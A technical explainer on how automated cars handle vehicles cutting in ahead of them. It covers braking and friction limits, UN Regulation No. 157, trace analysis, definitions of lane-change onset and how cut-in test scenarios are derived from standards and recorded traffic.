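A tyre can push against the road only so hard in any direction. Engineers draw this limit as a circle, known as Kamm's circle or the friction circle. The braking deceleration a_x and the lateral acceleration a_y have to satisfy

a_x² + a_y² ≤ (μg)²

where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is 9.8 m/s². Taking 8 m/s² as the limit on a dry road, as Althoff and Lösch do, μ is about 0.8.

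A gentle curve hardly affects braking. At 130 km/h on a curve with a radius of 1,000 m, the lateral acceleration is 1.3 m/s², which leaves √(8² − 1.3²), or 7.9 m/s², for braking. The loss is just over 1%, because the two accelerations add as squares. A hard swerve reduces braking much more. At a lateral acceleration of 6 m/s², the ego vehicle can brake at only 5.3 m/s², about a third less than in a straight line.

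Rain reduces the grip available for both braking and steering. Grip on a wet road varies with the tyres, the depth of the water and the speed, but half the dry value is a reasonable working figure. The ego vehicle can then brake at up to 4 m/s² in a straight line and 3.8 m/s² in the same curve, and it cannot swerve at 6 m/s². In the example case, it still avoids the crash if it reacts within 0.4 s, compared with 1.1 s on a dry road.

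Steering compares better with braking on a wet road. Halving the grip doubles the braking distance but lengthens the sidestep by only about 40%. In the earlier comparison, the speed above which steering needs less distance than braking therefore falls from 79 to 56 km/h. Slowing down in advance helps more than either, because the required deceleration is proportional to the square of the closing speed. Regulation No. 157 requires the system to adapt its speed to the weather.

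### Comfortable and emergency braking

In normal traffic, drivers use only a small part of the available grip. In Kruber and colleagues' drone recordings, only 0.9% of vehicles braked harder than 1.5 m/s², and only five of about 110,000 braked harder than 5 m/s², with a maximum of 6.3 m/s². Each vehicle was in view for about 14 s, so a driver will encounter such braking more often over a whole journey.

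Standards and regulations set limits between these everyday values and full braking. The ego vehicle in the example has 20 m available. The table gives the distance it would need at each deceleration if it reached that deceleration instantly.

| Deceleration | Where it applies | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s² | Exceeded by 0.9% of vehicles in Kruber and colleagues' recordings | 41 m |
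| 3.0 m/s² | Most that an ALKS may impose on an approaching car when it changes lanes normally | 21 m |
| 3.5 m/s² | Lower of two limits for adaptive cruise control | 18 m |
| 4.0 m/s² | Upper target when an ALKS stops because the driver has not taken over | 15 m |
| 5.0 m/s² | Above this, braking by an ALKS counts as an emergency manoeuvre | 12 m |
| 8.0 m/s² | Approximate limit on a dry road | 8 m |

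Braking at an everyday 1.5 m/s² would have been too weak even if the ego vehicle had started when the drift began, 33 m away. If the ego vehicle waits more than 0.7 s after the lane intrusion point, it has to brake at more than 5 m/s², which makes the example an emergency under Regulation No. 157. The regulation also calls for the vehicle to anticipate cut-ins so that it can brake gently. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) similarly calculates the latest moment at which a human driver can comfortably avoid the car ahead, checking braking first and then steering.

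Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, has to stay within narrower limits. *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) gives the deceleration limits in ISO 22179 as 3.5 and 5 m/s², with jerk limits of 2.5 and 5 m/s³. The paper assigns the higher pair to a speed of 20 m/s and the lower pair to 5 m/s, but this appears to be reversed, since hard automatic braking is more dangerous to following traffic on a highway.

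With the lower limits, a car on cruise control would hit the cutting-in vehicle in the example at a closing speed of about 22 km/h, even if the system reacted instantly. Braking takes 1.4 s to build up, which raises the distance needed from 18 to 25 m. With the higher limits, the car would just avoid the crash, provided the system reacted within 0.2 s. A driver who relies on cruise control would therefore have to brake, or the car's separate emergency braking would have to activate. ISO is revising its cruise control standard, ISO 15622.

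Some limits on braking lack a firm basis in comfort research. De Winkel and colleagues point out that ISO 22179 gives no empirical grounds for its values. They had 23 people in a moving driving simulator rate short pushes in different directions, with peaks of 0.4 to 2 m/s². Discomfort rose with acceleration. The effect of jerk is less clear. They report that higher jerk felt more comfortable, but also that longer pushes caused less discomfort, and a longer push with the same peak has lower jerk. The simulator could not reproduce sustained hard braking, so the results are of little use for judging emergencies.

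Peng, Wei and Solernou (2025) found in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* that sideways and rotational movements affected passengers' comfort more than speeding up and slowing down. This is another reason for an automated car to respond to an ordinary cut-in by easing off rather than moving over.

Under Regulation No. 157, an ALKS changing lanes must aim to add no more than 1 m/s² of lateral acceleration to what the curve of the road causes. A sine-wave lane change of 3.5 m must then last at least 4.7 s. All five cars that Mattas and colleagues tested would have met this limit.

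In a normal lane change, the regulation also forbids an ALKS from making a car approaching from behind brake harder than 3.0 m/s² to stay at least one second's travel behind it. The calculation allows the approaching driver a reaction time of 0.4 s if the ALKS was visibly moving sideways for a second beforehand, and 1.4 s otherwise. At the speeds in the example, the ALKS would need a gap of 50 or 61 m respectively when its tyre reaches the marking. The cutting-in vehicle left less than half of that, so an ALKS in its place would have had to wait.

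American cars are not bound by these rules. Mattas and colleagues examined 161 lane changes ahead of another test car, some made by human drivers and some by three of the assistance systems. Both kinds of lane change often started with less room than the similar rule in UN Regulation No. 171 requires. Most of the drivers behind barely braked, because people tend to accept a short gap for a while and let it grow again. One assisted lane change forced the driver behind to brake harder than 3 m/s². The occupants felt unsafe, and the team decided not to repeat it on a public road.

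### Loads, trailers and trucks

A heavy load does not change the formula for required deceleration, and in principle it does not reduce the deceleration the tyres can provide, because they grip harder under more weight. But the brakes must produce more force and absorb more energy. A 40-tonne truck at 90 km/h has 12.5 megajoules of kinetic energy, almost ten times as much as a 2-tonne car at 130 km/h. The air brakes of heavy trucks also take longer to build up force.

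Regulation No. 157 requires longer following distances for heavy vehicles than for cars. At 60 km/h, a car with an ALKS must stay at least 1.6 s (27 m) behind the vehicle ahead, and a heavy truck or bus at least 2.4 s (40 m). The regulation also restricts normal automated lane changes to cars and light vans.

A trailer makes it riskier to brake and steer at the same time, because it can swing sideways or push the towing vehicle off course. A vehicle with a trailer also takes longer to clear another car. If the driver can switch on an ALKS while towing, the manufacturer has to show that the whole combination meets the requirements, including those for vehicle dynamics and critical distances. The manufacturer also has to show how the system detects the trailer.

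When a truck cuts in, the closing speed is often high because trucks are slower than cars on most highways. But heavy vehicles take significantly longer than cars to change lanes, according to *In-depth Analysis of Durations of Discretionary Lane Changes on Freeway* (2021), which gives the ego vehicle more time to notice. Once in the lane, a truck is slow to speed up. In Kruber and colleagues' recordings, trucks' acceleration and braking varied less than half as much as cars', so the ego vehicle has to remove almost all of the closing speed itself.

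## How is the course of a cut-in analysed?

Engineers reconstruct a cut-in from traces, which are curves showing how a quantity changes over time. The most useful traces show the cutting-in vehicle's sideways position, the ego vehicle's acceleration, the speeds of both vehicles and the gap between them. Each key moment of the cut-in appears on one of these curves as a feature such as a bend, a crossing or a lowest point.

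### The example case, moment by moment

The table shows the example case from the first sideways movement onwards, assuming that the ego vehicle starts braking 0.35 s after the lane intrusion point and that its deceleration rises to 6 m/s² at a jerk of 12.65 m/s³.

| Moment | Time | Closing speed | Gap | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sideways movement | 0 s | 11.1 m/s | 32.8 m | 2.95 s |
| 0.375 m from the middle of the lane | 0.38 s | 11.1 m/s | 28.6 m | 2.58 s |
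| Tyre reaches the marking | 0.85 s | 11.1 m/s | 23.3 m | 2.10 s |
| Lane intrusion point | 1.15 s | 11.1 m/s | 20.0 m | 1.80 s |
| Brake onset | 1.50 s | 11.1 m/s | 16.1 m | 1.45 s |
| Peak deceleration reached | 1.97 s | 9.7 m/s | 11.1 m | 1.14 s |
| Smallest TTC | 2.55 s | 6.2 m/s | 6.5 m | 1.04 s |
| Equal speeds, smallest gap | 3.59 s | 0 | 3.2 m | Undefined |
| Gap restored to 45 m | About 34 s | Below 0 | 45 m | Undefined |

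The first four moments come from the other car's sideways position. While that car keeps its lane, the trace is a shallow wave, because drivers wander a little, and then it climbs steadily. The second row marks the limit of normal wandering in one of the United Nations' reference driver models. The cars do not overlap sideways until 1.70 s, so before then the ego vehicle would pass alongside the other car rather than hit it.

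The ego vehicle's acceleration trace bends downwards at brake onset, its slope is the jerk, and it levels off at the peak deceleration. While the deceleration builds up in the example, the ego vehicle slows by only 5 km/h. Real traces rarely bend so sharply, because a car already slows slightly when the driver lifts off the accelerator. *A Gradual Takeover Strategy of the Active Safety System* (2019) therefore determines brake onset from video of the driver's foot and from brake pressure.

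Before the braking, the two speed traces run parallel, 40 km/h apart. They cross at 3.59 s, and the area between them up to that point is the distance by which the gap shrinks. The gap is smallest at the crossing because the ego vehicle gains on the other car until then and falls back afterwards. If the smallest gap in a recording is at any other time, one of the measurements is wrong.

TTC reaches its lowest value a full second before the gap does. If the ego vehicle brakes at a constant rate a and the other car holds its speed, the gap at any moment is d_min + Δv² / 2a, where d_min is the smallest gap and Δv the closing speed. Dividing by Δv gives

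TTC = d_min / Δv + Δv / 2a

As Δv falls, the first term grows and the second shrinks. Their product stays constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when the gap is twice d_min (6.5 m in the example). After that, TTC rises even though the cars are still getting closer. When they are closest, the ego vehicle is 3.2 m behind the other car at 90 km/h, a headway of 0.13 s, and TTC is undefined.

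The last phase is by far the longest. The ego vehicle has to drop back almost 42 m to reach a gap of 45 m, the minimum recommended in Germany at 90 km/h. This takes 30 s if it drives 5 km/h slower than the other car, compared with about 2 s from brake onset to equal speeds. A recording that stops when the speeds match leaves this phase out.

### When does a lane change begin?

The start of the lane change, in the first row of the table, is the hardest to find in real data because drivers also drift within their lanes. Jokhio, Olleja and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Time-to-Lane-Change-Initiation Using Realistic Driving Data*, measured this drift in Volvos on the ring road around Gothenburg. When no other vehicle influenced the driver, the car's lateral speed was below 0.17 m/s 90% of the time, and its distance from the middle of the lane was at most 0.36 m on the left and 0.42 m on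 the right, also 90% of the time. Any definition of the start of a lane change has to distinguish it from movements of this size.

Some researchers identify the start of the manoeuvre from the car's position alone. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) places it 0.2 m from the middle of the lane, provided the car then keeps drifting the same way for at least half a second. Others use lateral speed. *Driving Style Recognition Like an Expert Using Semantic Privileged Information* (2025) uses the moment this speed first exceeds 0.34 m/s, while Lu and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.15 m/s, observed over one second.

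Olleja's doctoral thesis, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026), combines a speed rule with a position rule. A lane change starts when the lateral speed reaches 0.15 m/s. If it never does, the lane change starts when the vehicle is moving towards the new lane and is 5 cm or less from the marking. The position rule covers drivers who move across very slowly.

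The definitions give quite different results. The table shows them for a smooth lane change of 3.5 m in 5 s, in which the lateral acceleration follows a sine wave.

| Definition of the start | Used by | Reached after | Sideways movement by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral speed of 0.15 m/s | Olleja; Lu and colleagues | 0.53 s | 0.03 m |
| Lateral speed of 0.34 m/s | *Driving Style Recognition Like an Expert Using Semantic Privileged Information* | 0.82 s | 0.10 m |
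| 0.2 m from the middle of the lane | *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* | 1.06 s | 0.20 m |
| 0.375 m from the middle of the lane | United Nations reference driver | 1.33 s | 0.375 m |
| Tyre reaches the marking | Simplest definition | 1.82 s | 0.85 m |

The 0.15 m/s threshold puts the start of the cut-in 0.8 s earlier than the 0.375 m zone does. At the example's closing speed, the gap shrinks by 9 m in that time.

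Lateral speed reveals a lane change earlier than distance does because it rises first, but it also produces more false alarms. In normal driving it exceeds 0.17 m/s for a tenth of the time, so the 0.15 m/s threshold gives some false positives, which Olleja accepts. This threshold was chosen after trying values between 0.10 and 0.30 m/s on recorded lane changes. Jokhio and colleagues found that with thresholds of 0.20 m/s or more, the car had typically crossed the marking before it reached the threshold. This is surprising, since a car that stays below 0.20 m/s needs more than 4 s just to reach the marking, and whole lane changes on highways often take no longer than that. Either these drivers moved over very gently or the recorded lateral speeds were too low. The best threshold may therefore differ with other equipment.

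The Volvos also measured their own position between the lane markings. An ego vehicle has to estimate another car's lateral speed from a distance, so its readings are noisier and a low threshold would cause more false alarms.

Another approach projects both vehicles' paths into the future and checks whether they meet. One of the United Nations' reference drivers works this way. Olleja warns that without further conditions, a small movement within the lane or a bend in the road can look like the start of a cut-in.

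Some definitions of the start work only on recordings. *On the quantification of the spatiotemporal impact* (2024) sets it at the instant when the lateral position stops oscillating and begins to change steadily in one direction, which can be recognised only afterwards. In the 5 s lane change, a system that requires a lateral speed of 0.15 m/s for a full second can confirm the start only at 1.53 s, and one that requires half a second of drift after the first 0.2 m can confirm it only at 1.56 s. Both times are less than 0.3 s before the tyre reaches the marking.

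Indicators often give little or no early notice of a lane change. Jokhio and colleagues found that drivers signalled before moving over in 1,073 (60%) of 1,791 lane changes. Most of those who signalled began the lane change within two seconds. Germany requires automated vehicles to signal at least three to five seconds ahead.

### How quickly people respond

Drivers seem to use the lane marking as their cue to brake. *A Gradual Takeover Strategy of the Active Safety System* examined 249 normal and 77 dangerous cut-ins, and in both groups most drivers began to brake when the other car reached the line, though they braked earlier in the dangerous cases. The paper therefore starts its system's risk assessment at the line, which matches drivers' habits but gives up the earlier warning provided by the car's drift towards it.

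Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios*, tested 58 drivers in a moving-cabin simulator. The drivers were travelling at 80 to 120 km/h in the right-hand lane, without knowing what the other vehicles would do, when a car 20 m away suddenly cut in at 120 km/h. On average they braked after 1.62 s and reached their peak deceleration of 8.4 m/s² another 0.73 s later. This is a jerk of about 11.5 m/s³, close to the reference driver's 12.65 m/s³. All but four drivers braked rather than steered, and two crashed. When a vehicle ahead instead braked at 8 m/s², 49 of the 58 steered and 18 crashed.

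The smallest TTC in the cut-in averaged 0.92 s. At the planned speeds, the ego vehicle would not close in on a car that cuts in at 120 km/h, so either that car must have slowed down afterwards or some drivers were going faster than planned. The times and decelerations are therefore more useful than the TTC.

The reaction time also depends on the moment from which it is measured. Suppose the average driver from this experiment is driving the ego vehicle in the example. If the driver's 1.62 s reaction time is measured from the first sideways movement, braking begins at a gap of 14.8 m and uses 11.2 m of it, leaving 3.6 m. If it is measured from the moment the tyre reaches the marking, the gap is 5.3 m when braking begins, and the driver crashes. A reaction time is therefore of little use for judging a cut-in unless its starting point is stated.

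### What each indicator misses

Alhuraish and colleagues replay a cut-in ahead of a Waymo car, in which the other car braked while changing lanes in 2.5 s. The case shows that a single number can be misleading. The table lists the values they give and adds the required deceleration.

| Moment | Gap | Closing speed | TTC | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change begins | 12.0 m | Below 0 | Undefined | None |
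| Centre of the car crosses the marking | 7.6 m | 3.0 m/s | 2.5 s | 0.6 m/s² |
| Lane change ends | 5.0 m | 4.4 m/s | 1.1 s | 1.9 m/s² |
| 3 s later | 5.5 m | About 0 | Above 3 s | About 0 |

TTC is undefined at the start, so an ego vehicle that relied on it would not respond to a car moving in 12 m ahead. Then the other driver brakes, and TTC drops to 1.1 s. *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* notes that TTC works poorly when the relative speed changes.

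TTC can also exaggerate the danger. Its lowest value here, 1.1 s, is below the 1.8 s at the lane intrusion point of the example, but the ego vehicle needs to brake at only 1.9 m/s² to lose 4.4 m/s within 5.0 m, compared with 3.1 m/s² in the example. TTC does not account for how much speed the ego vehicle has to lose. Required deceleration does, but it assumes that the other driver has stopped braking, which was not true here.

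The gap is always defined but does not account for speed. Alhuraish and colleagues grade a cut-in as critical if the gap is below 5 m when the centre of the car crosses the marking, moderate if it is between 5 and 10 m, and low from 10 m upwards. In the example case, the gap at that moment would have been 13 m if the ego vehicle had not braked, so the cut-in would count as low severity even though a collision would have been 1.2 s away.

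The replay doesn't include even the smallest gap. The paper describes the gap as stabilising after it reached 5.0 m, but the Waymo car was still closing at 4.4 m/s then, so the gap must have kept shrinking. If TTC was smallest at 5.0 m and the closing speed fell at a constant rate, the cars came within about 2.5 m of each other, because in that case the smallest TTC occurs at twice the smallest gap.

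When the cars are travelling at similar speeds, it can help to look at their positions rather than at any ratio. In *Analysis of Human Driver Behavior in Highway Cut-in Scenarios*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied drivers' responses to such cut-ins in a simulator and plotted the two cars' relative positions.

### How closely drivers cut in ahead of Waymo's cars

Alhuraish and colleagues drew their 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo's cars, and the 3,172 ahead of human drivers, from 25,906 recorded scenes. Each scene lasts 9.1 s, with ten measurements a second. The Waymo car had to drive at 18 km/h or more for at least five seconds, so the sample includes main roads in cities as well as highways. A program counted a lane change as a cut-in if it met eight conditions. For example, the front of the car changing lanes had to be within 25 m of the follower when the car entered the lane, and the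 car's lateral speed had to reach 0.3 m/s.

The 2 m difference between the median gaps (7.58 m and 9.57 m) is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with how much the gaps vary within each group. To compare gaps at similar speeds, they looked at followers driving at 40 to 65 km/h, whose median gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 m. They recommend that automated cars keep at least 2 m of extra distance when there is traffic in the next lane.

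Waymo's cars were also travelling faster, so the difference in headway is larger in time than in distance. Based on the median speeds, the headway after the cut-in was roughly 0.6 s for Waymo's cars and 1.0 s for the human drivers. Within two seconds of the cut-in, Waymo's cars slowed down by a median of 2.4 km/h and the human drivers by 1.4 km/h, so in most cases neither had to brake hard.

Alhuraish and colleagues say that drivers approach Waymo's cars at a higher closing speed and take this as a sign that they expect the car to give way. This interpretation is doubtful because most of the cutting-in cars were faster, so the gap was growing, and a driver who pulls away after cutting in needs less room than one who is slower.

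The median lane change in the data also lasted only 0.6 s, counted from when the car's centre crossed the marking. That is too short for a car to reach the middle of the new lane. The program marked a lane change as complete once the car was within 1.5 m of the middle, which in a 3.5 m lane is only 0.25 m past the marking. The durations therefore probably cover only a small part of the manoeuvre. The scenes are also too short to study how Waymo's cars restore their following distance, which can take half a minute.

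### Reacting at the marking or predicting the lane change

A system can treat the other car as the new vehicle ahead once it has entered the lane, or it can respond as soon as a lane change looks likely. Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues at Delft University of Technology compared the two in *Comparative Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Strategies at Highway Merges* (2020). Their reactive system waits until the centre of the other car crosses the lane boundary. In the example, this happens 1.75 s after the drift begins. By then the gap is 13 m and the ego vehicle has to brake at 4.6 m/s², up from 1.9 m/s² at the start of the drift.

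The simulation covered a two-lane highway 7.3 km long, with an entry ramp and a 300 m merging lane. Either 250 or 750 vehicles an hour joined from the ramp, and automated cars made up between 0 and 90% of the traffic on the main road. Each combination was simulated ten times for half an hour. The predictive system responded from the start of each lane change and slowed in advance for cars on the ramp. Simulated drivers could abandon a lane change if the car behind would have had to brake too hard.

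When ramp traffic was heavy and half the cars had reactive systems, drivers abandoned about 30 lane changes, compared with fewer than one with predictive systems. Vehicles merged later and more slowly in front of cars with reactive systems, because no vehicle made room for them. For cut-ins ahead of the automated cars, Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues calculated a risk value that combines the probability of a crash with its energy. The risk peaked about halfway through the lane change with the reactive system and stayed low throughout with the predictive system.

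They also counted conflicts, in which two vehicles pass the same point less than half a second apart. Conflicts increased with the share of automated cars of either type, partly because these cars changed speed more gently than the simulated human drivers. To isolate the effect of prediction, they repeated the comparison with all vehicles using the same model for following the car ahead.

| Ramp traffic | Conflicts, reactive | Conflicts, predictive | Abandoned lane changes, reactive | Abandoned lane changes, predictive |
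|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 62.2 | 3.7 | 23 | 0 |
| Heavy | 411.3 | 6.3 | 149 | 0 |

These differences are so large partly because the prediction is perfect. In the equations, the predictive system detects a lane change as soon as the simulated driver decides to make it, and it never mistakes a drift for a cut-in. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues acknowledge that they idealised the sensors and used a simple rule for prediction. The results are therefore an upper limit on what prediction can achieve.

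*Testing predictive automated driving systems* (Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues, 2022) reports trials of real prediction on a French test track. The test car drove at 50 km/h while a dummy vehicle merged ahead of it at 10 km/h, giving the same 40 km/h closing speed as in the example. In the hardest version, the dummy moved over so late that the test car would have reached it 1.5 s before the lane change was complete if it had not responded. The predictive system used neural networks trained to recognise an upcoming lane change from camera images and radar data. The baseline was a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating an object's motion from noisy measurements.

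In one run of the hardest version, the predictive system detected the lane change after 0.5 s and the baseline after 1.2 s. The table gives the averages for both systems and an average for human drivers from another study. It also applies these averages to the example, on the assumption that the ego vehicle brakes at the moment of detection.

| | Time to detect the lane change | Gap left in the example | Required deceleration |
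|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive system | 0.77 s | 24.2 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| Human drivers | 1.08 s | 20.8 m | 3.0 m/s² |
| Baseline | 1.56 s | 15.4 m | 4.0 m/s² |

According to the test track's operator, the car was the only one it had tested that avoided a collision in the hardest version without human help. The 0.8 s gain over the baseline is substantial, and more realistic than the Delft result because the system worked from real sensor data.

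However, the dummy made the task easier. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues point out that dummies move rigidly and in straight lines, with no other traffic and nothing in the background, so they are easy to detect and predict. The dummy in the cut-in tests also always completed its lane change, so the tests did not measure how often the system would brake for a car that was only wandering. Such unnecessary braking is the main drawback of reacting early. On recorded video the predictive system took 0.65 s on average, so its speed, at least, does not seem to depend on the dummy.

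In *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show how traces can mislead when a system drives through a recorded scenario. They connected Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, to CarMaker, a program that simulates how a car moves. They took the cut-in from the drone recordings of German highways that Lu and colleagues also used. In it, a car in the left-hand lane accelerates, moves right and settles ahead of the ego vehicle.

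The traces show the positions of both cars and the ego vehicle's acceleration. The lane change starts at 49.378 s and the cut-in follows 0.81 s later, at 50.188 s. When the lane change started, the gap was about 36 m, compared with 7 m in the original recording. Bi and colleagues attribute the difference to Apollo detecting the other car and slowing down. But the gap was already longer when the lane change began, so braking in response to the cut-in cannot explain it. Apollo must have been driving further back from the outset, as it did when following another vehicle, where the gap never fell below 120 m.

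The simulated cut-in was therefore much easier than the recorded one, and it shows little about how Apollo would handle a 7 m gap. The simulator also gave Apollo the exact position and speed of every vehicle, so the test did not cover detection. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues avoided the gap problem by timing the dummy's lane change according to the TTC, so that the test car faced the intended cut-in.

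## How are cut-in test cases derived?

Someone has to choose the speeds, the gap and the sideways movement before a test like the one on the French track. Developers could avoid that choice by driving an automated car until its crash record proved it safe, but they would have to drive an enormous distance.

### Why test kilometres are not enough

*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo et al., 2023) cites an estimate that a system for highway driving needs 6.62 billion test kilometres. This is ten times the 662 million km driven per fatal crash on German motorways, so a car exactly as safe as human drivers would have ten fatal crashes on average. Under a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, it would have five or fewer with a probability of about 7%, close to the 5% error that researchers usually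 accept. A car twice as safe would have five on average, which gives it a slightly better than even chance of having five or fewer and passing the test.

Wang and colleagues describe this as proof that the car is twice as good as human drivers, but it only shows that the car is better than human drivers. The test can be shorter if the car has no fatal crash. It then needs to cover three times the average distance, or 2.0 billion km, but a car would have to be 4.3 times as safe as human drivers to have an even chance of driving that far without a fatal crash.

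At 100 km/h, 1,000 cars driving day and night would take seven and a half years to cover 6.62 billion km. Counting injury crashes, which are much more frequent than fatal ones, would give a result sooner, but it would not measure the rate of deaths. The calculation assumes that the system stays the same throughout, whereas a software change would in principle restart the count. Wang and colleagues add that the distance would be even longer if the benchmark left out careless drivers.

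*Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026), a guideline from the Japanese carmakers' association JAMA, gives another estimate of the test distance, 17.7 billion km. JAMA also objects that companies usually keep test results confidential and that authorities could hardly re-analyse so much data. Even a very long test might miss the one combination of circumstances that causes a crash after the car goes on sale.

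Driving at random is also a wasteful way to test cut-ins. At the rate in Lu and colleagues' German recordings, a car would meet about 68 million cut-ins within 10 m over 6.62 billion km, and almost all of them would be harmless. In scenario-based testing, engineers leave out the uneventful driving and stage selected situations in simulation, on test tracks and sometimes on the road. They can repeat each test exactly. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) adds that the analysis of a set of scenarios hardly depends on how a particular system works, so testers can reuse it for other systems. But the evidence is only as good as the selection, because a system can pass every test and still crash in a cut-in that nobody thought to include.

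### From words to numbers

Engineers describe a scenario at three levels. A functional scenario describes the situation in words. For the cut-in, it might read "the ego vehicle keeps its lane on a straight highway, and a vehicle from the next lane moves in ahead of it". This covers both a lorry pulling out and a car that overtakes and squeezes in. A logical scenario adds parameters and the range of values each may take. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, so that a simulator or a test driver can run it. The table shows these steps for the cut-in, with ranges chosen for illustration.

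| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's speed | 60–130 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Cutting-in vehicle's speed | 50–130 km/h | 90 km/h |
| Gap at the lane intrusion point | 5–100 m | 20 m |
| Lateral speed | 0.2–2.2 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| Cutting-in vehicle's braking | 0–6 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| Lane width | 3.25–3.75 m | 3.5 m |
| Friction coefficient | 0.3–0.8 | 0.8 |

Ten values for each of the seven parameters would already make ten million concrete scenarios, so testers have to sample from the ranges.

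Parameters that seem minor, such as road friction, can decide the outcome. JAMA expects an automated car to drive stably on highways with a friction coefficient as low as 0.3. The tyres can then brake the car at only about 2.9 m/s², slightly less than the 3.1 m/s² that the example requires even without delay. A car that easily avoids a collision in this cut-in on a dry road would therefore crash on the slippery one if it waited until the lane intrusion point to brake. JAMA's value is for a locked wheel, and anti-lock brakes may achieve a little more. Because such conditions matter, JAMA first defines the cut-in and then adds poor grip or impaired sensors to it.

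Most studies vary fewer parameters. *Construction Test Set and Risk Assessment of Cut-in Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses four from ISO 34502: the ego vehicle's speed, the speed difference, the lateral speed and the gap. These four do not cover a case like the Waymo one, in which the other driver cuts in and then brakes.

### Describing everything else

Any test also needs a road, weather and other surroundings. The German research project PEGASUS, which developed methods for assessing automated highway driving, sorted these into six layers so that testers would not forget any. Shi and colleagues specified these layers for their cut-ins.

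| Layer | What it covers | Shi and colleagues' cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Course, lanes, surface | Straight asphalt highway with three lanes |
| Roadside infrastructure | Signs and similar objects | 120 km/h speed limit |
| Temporary changes | Roadworks | Not used |
| Moving objects | Positions and speeds | The four parameters |
| Environment | Weather | Sunny |
| Digital information | Messages between vehicles | Not used |

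Only the fourth layer varies in the tests, so every generated case takes place on a dry, straight road, and the results do not apply to rain or bends.

Some properties depend on more than one layer. Friction, for example, depends on the road surface in the first layer and the rain in the fifth. JAMA argues that the word "rain" is enough for a person but not for a car, because rain weakens its sensor signals and reduces its grip. JAMA therefore sorts influences by what they disturb. Perception disturbances affect what the sensors detect, traffic disturbances affect the car's decisions, and vehicle-dynamics disturbances affect how it moves. The cut-in is a traffic disturbance, while rain can disturb both perception and dynamics.

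### Where the cut-in sits in the catalogue

Scenarios can come from recordings, but JAMA considers it unsafe to rely on these alone, because the scenarios can only be as complete as the recorded data. It cites PEGASUS as an example of this approach. Recorded paths also rarely show why a sensor failed or a car lost grip.

JAMA instead derives its catalogue by combining three short lists. The road can be an ordinary section, a merge, a branch or an intersection. The ego vehicle can keep its lane, change lanes or turn. The surrounding vehicle can drive straight, change lanes or swerve, or turn, and it may come from the same direction, from the side or head-on. JAMA then removes the impossible combinations, which leaves 58.

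In JAMA's catalogue, the cut-in is scenario No. 4, in which the ego vehicle keeps its lane on an ordinary section of road and another vehicle moves into it. No. 12 covers a cut-in while the ego vehicle is changing lanes. Merges and branches have their own versions because a driver whose lane is ending behaves differently from one who wants to overtake. JAMA treats cut-ins from the left and the right as equivalent at this stage. The catalogue is smaller for highways because they have no intersections.

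ISO 34502, which covers only controlled-access highways, uses the same approach. The similarity reflects the standard's origins. According to METI (2021), Japan's economy ministry, the country's SAKURA research project proposed the standard together with other countries.

Anyone can check this method for missing combinations without waiting for them to occur in traffic, but it cannot produce anything that the three lists leave out. JAMA therefore compares the catalogue with crash data from Germany, the United States and Japan.

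It also deliberately excludes the time before a danger materialises, which it leaves to competition between manufacturers. Cut-in tests therefore need not reward a system for noticing early that a driver in the next lane is about to move over.

### What recorded traffic adds

The catalogue contains no parameter values. To turn scenario No. 4 into a logical scenario, engineers extract cut-ins from recorded traffic, measure the parameters of each cut-in and fit a distribution to every parameter. They then check whether the parameters depend on each other.

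Drawing the gap and the speed difference independently produces cut-ins that rarely happen in real traffic. Shi and colleagues found that drivers cutting in left a gap about 0.4 m shorter for each m/s by which they were faster than the car behind. Ignoring this relationship would pair short gaps with slow cutting-in vehicles too often and make the test set look more dangerous than real traffic.

#### The heuristic method

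Stepien, Thal and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Heuristics to Generate Test Cases for Automated Driving Safety Evaluation*, wanted a small set of tests covering both dangerous and everyday cut-ins. They divided their recorded cut-ins into 229 severe and 2,068 normal ones and analysed the two groups separately. The fitted gap distribution is centred on 14.4 m for the severe cut-ins and 47.1 m for the normal ones.

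They then used regression, which predicts one parameter from others, to look for dependence between the parameters. The two cars' speeds were closely linked. In the severe group, the cutting-in vehicle's speed explained 95% of the variation in the ego vehicle's speed. The other parameters were largely independent.

To build a test case, the method sets the independent parameters first and then those that depend on them. If two parameters depend on each other, as the speeds do, it starts with the one the regression explains less well. Stepien and colleagues generated 20 severe and 20 normal cases this way and compared them with the same number of random draws. The table summarises the cases they list, with the TTC calculated from the initial values.

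| | Severe, heuristic | Severe, random | Normal, heuristic | Normal, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 2.1–13.0 m | 10.2–25.6 m | 19.5–101.5 m | 12.4–70.1 m |
| Lateral speed | 1.3–2.2 m/s | 0.5–1.4 m/s | 0.2–2.2 m/s | 0.4–1.2 m/s |
| Highest closing speed | 0.9 km/h | 12.4 km/h | 28.2 km/h | 32.4 km/h |
| Shortest TTC | 8.4 s | 4.3 s | 6.0 s | 5.1 s |

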